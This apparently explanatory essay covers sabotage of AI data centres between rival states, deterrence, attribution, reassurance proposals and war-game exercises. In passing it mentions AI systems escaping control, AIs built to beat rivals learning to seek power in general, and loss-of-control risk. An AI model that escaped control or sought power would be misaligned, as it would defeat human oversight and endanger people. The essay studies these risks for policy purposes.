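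Building data centres underground protects them better but costs more. UA.News reports that Russia plans to do this after Ukraine's strikes. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lay so deep inside a mountain that Israel had no bomb able to destroy it and needed American help. But a buried data centre still needs power lines at the surface, as well as cooling equipment, because it turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. An attacker could stop the computers by destroying these, although the chips would survive.

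A country can also move its data and compute abroad to protect them. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let the government keep its data in the cloud, and Amazon then helped move more than 10 petabytes out of the country. This protected records very well. Moving compute abroad is harder, because the host needs spare chips and electricity and may become a target itself, as the Gulf states did.

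Most protection burdens defenders from the start, even if no one ever attacks. If extra security slows a company's research by 5 per cent, the company loses about 18 days a year. In the earlier example, losing two of five sites delayed a training run by 33 days. On those figures, the extra security is worthwhile for the company only if it expects such an attack more than about once every two years. A government would also consider the danger of war, so it has a reason to fund protection that the company would reject. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially.

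The "preempt" half of this approach means damaging the rival's means of attack before it can use them. For example, a government might disable the servers of a hacking unit that was preparing to sabotage a laboratory. Mueller warns that such operations could start a major war between the United States and China. The rival would have trouble telling them apart from the start of a wider attack.

### When only missiles would still work

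Good protection could make the remaining attacks more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that leading AI projects may become very hard to hack, because they could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software. Better guards and surveillance might also stop saboteurs. A rival that still wanted to halt the project could then threaten it only with missiles.

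A government might wrongly believe that its rival is training the most advanced AI so far in a particular data centre. If it had no quieter way to intervene, it might fire on the building and risk nuclear war. The situation could become unstable even if only one country lost its ability to sabotage the leader, since that country might see a military strike as its only way to survive.

Whether strong defences against sabotage make war more likely overall depends on how often a blocked saboteur would launch a missile strike instead. Suppose that with weak defences a rival carries out ten hidden attacks in a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of war is then about 10 per cent. With strong defences there are no hidden attacks, but a missile strike would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to war. Strong defences make war less likely as long as the chance of a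 missile strike during the decade is below about 19 per cent.

It would probably stay below that level between nuclear powers if James Fearon is right that AGI wouldn't free either side from nuclear retaliation. Leaders who were sure that a rival was about to escape retaliation might be much more willing to fire. The argument is therefore a good reason to improve communication between governments while improving security, but not to leave laboratories open to hackers, who can also steal models.

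Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could buy time for safety research. In their view, both deterrence and an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear war, but they can't say which would raise it more. They expect threats of sabotage to work only until more efficient algorithms and better chips let developers do without huge data centres. They also worry that AI systems built to prevail over a rival state may learn to seek power in general.

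### Why hidden attacks weaken threats

A threat to retaliate works only if the attacker expects the victim to identify who was responsible. Suppose sabotage has an expected benefit of 5 and takes resources worth 1. If the victim has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the attacker and retaliating, a punishment of about 4.5 is enough to deter it. If that chance falls to 10 per cent, the punishment has to exceed 40. Few rivals would believe that a victim would carry out a threat that severe over a spoiled training run.

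*AI Security Priorities* finds that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, often to a particular group, but has more difficulty producing evidence that others will accept. This difficulty matters most for sanctions that need allies' support. A private warning doesn't require public proof if the rival knows what it did.

Mueller considers better attribution desirable under every approach. But the best evidence often comes from spying inside the rival's networks, and a rival that discovers the spying may think it is preparation for an attack.

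Large attacks are easier to deter. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and seriously damaging such a large industry would take much more than a few strikes. China's nuclear weapons protect its industry in a similar way. But a threat of nuclear retaliation isn't believable below some level of damage, and Mueller thinks even the victim may not know that level in advance.

Governments can try to make smaller threats more believable by announcing red lines, but a precise line lets the rival work out how far it can safely go. They can also put data centres near towns, so that an attack would kill civilians and make the victim more likely to escalate. But the remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend are better if deterrence fails, and few democracies would openly use a town to shield a data centre.

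### A proportionate answer to a spoiled training run

Bombing would almost certainly be a disproportionate response to hidden sabotage. International law lets a state use force in self-defence against an armed attack, and a corrupted training run that injures nobody and breaks no equipment probably isn't one. The law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state takes to make another state stop breaking its obligations. They have to be proportionate to the harm and can't involve force.

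A government could match its response to the damage and to its confidence about who was responsible. If it only suspected a rival, it might privately ask for an explanation and give the laboratory more protection. If its intelligence was strong, it could expel diplomats, charge the hackers or impose sanctions on the companies that helped them. Repeated sabotage might justify disabling the computers used for it. An attack that caused a fire or killed someone would call for a different kind of response.

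*AI Security Priorities* asks independent researchers to work out principles of this kind, covering theft of weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on supply chains and coercion of staff. It advises against publishing a fixed list of offences and penalties, so that the government keeps some flexibility.

The obvious penalty for an attack would be to sabotage one of the attacker's own training runs, but this threat deters some attackers better than others. Suppose the United States is four months ahead of China, and each sabotages the other, delaying both by two months. The United States keeps its four-month lead, so China has gained nothing if it hoped to overtake. But if China feared that American superintelligence was imminent, it has gained two months to prepare and might gladly accept the same exchange again. Mueller similarly compares a losing state to a chess player who might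 be happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A threat to retaliate in kind is therefore weakest against a government that fears its rival's superintelligence, which is the case MAIM addresses. To deter that government, the victim would have to threaten something it valued more than its AI.

### What Russia and Ukraine's exchange shows

Russia and Ukraine are the only countries so far to have exchanged sustained strikes on data centres. Russia began its strikes in late September 2026, Ukraine hit back in October, and Russian drones were still attacking Ukrainian data centres in December. Retaliation in kind did not stop the attacks, even though Ukraine's strikes knocked out roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity.

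The threat of retaliation hadn't prevented the first attacks either. Russia had more to lose from such an exchange because its digital services are more centralised than Ukraine's, but it started one anyway. Its planners may have underestimated Ukraine's drones or expected Ukraine to attack Russian data centres eventually, whatever Russia did.

These events are weaker evidence about peacetime. Both countries were already bombing each other's energy and industry, so attacking one more type of target added little to the harm either expected. Russia might also have attacked more often if Ukraine had not responded. The exchange does suggest that a victim may respond to punishment by protecting itself, as Yandex did when it moved its supercomputers. The one known pause in that autumn's attacks on infrastructure, Ukraine's two-week halt to refinery strikes, reportedly came from American pressure.

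Iran's warning that it will attack data centres if the war resumes is also a threat of punishment. It might restrain the Gulf states and American companies more than it restrains the American government, which has less to lose from an attack on a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

### How officials respond in exercises

Because no government has yet faced a confirmed attack meant to stop its AI research, some of the best evidence about how officials would respond comes from exercises. In RAND's "Day After" series, participants are given a crisis and asked to advise the US government, in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. In one scenario, which RAND ran six times, China announces a $200 billion AGI programme. Predd and colleagues found that belief in a first-mover advantage was associated with more aggressive advice in this exercise.

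*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, in which participants had to advise on a massive cyberattack whose source the government struggled to identify. Advisers in that position can begin repairs at once, but they can't sensibly choose whom to punish. If the culprit is an AI that nobody controls, there may be no government to deter.

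Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri ran games at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in which American policymakers faced a simulated deadly cyberattack. They concluded in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. This makes deterrence harder because a rival can't easily predict a response that American officials haven't worked out themselves.

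Exercises with only American players show how Washington might react, but not whether its threats would deter Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an attempt to fill this gap. On 21 July 2026, members of two House of Representatives committees played the American side in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The agent should be good at imitating what Chinese hackers usually do, but it is a less reliable guide to what Chinese leaders would do if they feared American superintelligence, because none of those operations took place in such circumstances.

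RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for officials, executives, academics and international partners. Running many simulations helps identify reactions that recur, but it doesn't make the scenarios' assumptions more accurate. In the centre's newsletter, Girven describes the policy area as still largely speculative and presents the exercises as practice for it.

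### Promises not to attack

Reassurance is meant to remove the fear behind an attack. Mueller's suggestions include joint AI projects between American and Chinese companies, more openness about American plans, and deliberately leaving data centres exposed. Even an international project that excluded China might reassure Beijing a little if America's partners could restrain Washington.

He is cautious about how much any of this would achieve. A state's reputation changes slowly, and a suspicious rival will notice whatever confirms its suspicions. Exposed data centres reassure a rival only if it believes it could damage them enough, which is hard to do when an industry is as large and spread out as America's. Rewards can also stop at any time, so they work best when they continue from year to year and depend on good behaviour.

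A payoff table in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows how much reassurance two rivals might need to avoid a race. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, any doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. If sanctions reduced a racing country's payoff by 0.5, it would do better to hold back whenever it thought the rival more likely than not to do the same. Reassurance and punishment can thus support each other, provided that states can verify who is racing.

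Michael Mazarr's proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines reassurance with protection. It has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to trace attacks.
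- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to become desperate.
- It would make its AI industry, and society generally, better able to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

The proposal depends on a prediction that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no single moment would give one country the chance to dominate the rest, and leaders would have little reason to strike. Mazarr instead expects a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered disease or an AI that escapes control, and attacking a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

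He also argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, because it replaces retaliation after an attack with constant readiness to attack first. A country might reach superintelligence before its rival acted and use it to block the sabotage, so the threat of sabotage could encourage the rush to superintelligence that it was meant to prevent.

Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't create trust, since either country could break one in a crisis. But there is an encouraging precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, made only a few years after India had considered bombing Kahuta. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, and there has been no confirmed attack on one, despite a war in 1999 and four days of strikes in May 2025. Both also had nuclear weapons for most of that time, so fear of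 retaliation probably explains much of this restraint. The lists are still useful because they make it harder to claim that an attack on a protected site was a mistake.

Two parts of Mazarr's plan could undermine the promise. Intensive spying on Chinese laboratories looks much like preparation for sabotage, and a country that invests heavily to keep up may seem to be racing. His prediction of gradual progress is also less reassuring than it was. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and many small advances in quick succession could alarm a rival as much as one large one.

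Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that requires less of China. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. It would not try to win the race or limit its speed. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to fire before the enemy's missiles land.

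If the strategy worked, it would make an attack by either side less likely. China would gain less by striking an industry that could recover, and the United States would have less reason to attack Chinese laboratories if it expected to survive a Chinese breakthrough. The strategy could also begin without an agreement, a considerable advantage over plans that depend on inspections. Its weak point is the countermeasures against Chinese weapons. Extra transformers would not threaten China, but its leaders might see a defence that could stop their missiles as preparation for a first strike.

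### A world held in check by threats of sabotage

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a world where countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects with three alternatives. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Barnett and Scher prefer the alternative in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use them. The other two are a US government project to reach powerful AI first, and light regulation much like today's. They rate four dangers in each case, including the danger that the world gets stuck with bad values or a lasting tyranny.

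| Course of events | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They imply that threats of sabotage would make war more likely than light regulation would, but would also make AI development slower and therefore safer. Someone less worried about losing control of AI could accept every rating and still prefer light regulation.

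Barnett and Scher think stability would depend on how well states can see each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country would need to make a dangerous advance in secret. Sabotage might also become harder each time because the victim repairs the flaw the attacker used, so the attacker could eventually run out of methods.

Laboratories would need to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. OpenAI and Anthropic are now near the bottom of this narrow range, as their defences reportedly come close to stopping criminal syndicates but not leading intelligence services. Nearly every protective measure that Mazarr or Frelinger and Mueller recommend would push them towards the top of the range or beyond it. A government therefore has to choose between protecting its laboratories from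 sabotage and keeping sabotage possible on both sides.

States could make a secret advance take longer by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. They might also have to delete their most capable models, which a rival would find very hard to verify. Barnett and Scher also raise the idea of banning data centres in bunkers or submarines, which would rule out the underground sites Russia is planning.

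Even if a stable balance kept China and the United States from fearing domination by each other, companies in both countries might still create danger by rushing to build superintelligence for profit. In the simplest version of RAND's game-theoretic model of the race, both countries end up sabotaging each other. RAND also extends the model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse, and finds that shared dangers could give the two countries a reason to cooperate.

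### What governments have declared

The United States has said that its AI is worth defending but has said little about what it would do to an attacker. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, and the White House warned in its July 2025 AI plan against rivals free-riding on American innovation. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* found that the government still had no clear commitments to protect privately owned AI or to punish attacks on it, and that no office was responsible for making them. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society.

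It recommends a detailed, mostly secret plan for officials and a shorter public statement for rivals. This would require little new technology but much coordination between departments. The public statement could backfire by revealing which sites are most valuable and how worried the government is about them. That risk is small for data centres that anyone can find in satellite images, and larger for a little-known supplier that several laboratories depend on.

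Washington has since punished particular cases of AI theft. In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and the investors linked to it, more than two years after prosecutors first charged Linwei Ding with stealing AI secrets. A foreign government can't tell from these sanctions how Washington would respond to sabotage.

A combination of threats and a mutual promise probably helped reduce Chinese theft of American business secrets for a year or two. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and the following year Washington prepared sanctions. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping then agreed in September 2015 that neither government would use hacking to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye recorded far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, but the fall had begun before the agreement, and a reorganisation of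 China's armed forces may explain part of it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A similar agreement on sabotage would be harder to enforce because sabotage is harder to detect.

Existing commitments cover attacks on AI only indirectly. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed guidelines under which states should not use cyberattacks to damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The guidelines are not binding. Each state decides what counts as critical, so the United States could include its largest AI data centres without other states' agreement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which reduces one danger of AI but does not protect laboratories from attack.

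Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in May 2026 by asking their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI. Neither government is known to have promised since then not to interfere with the other's AI projects. A working channel would still be useful, because a government whose training run failed suspiciously could ask about it before deciding how to respond.
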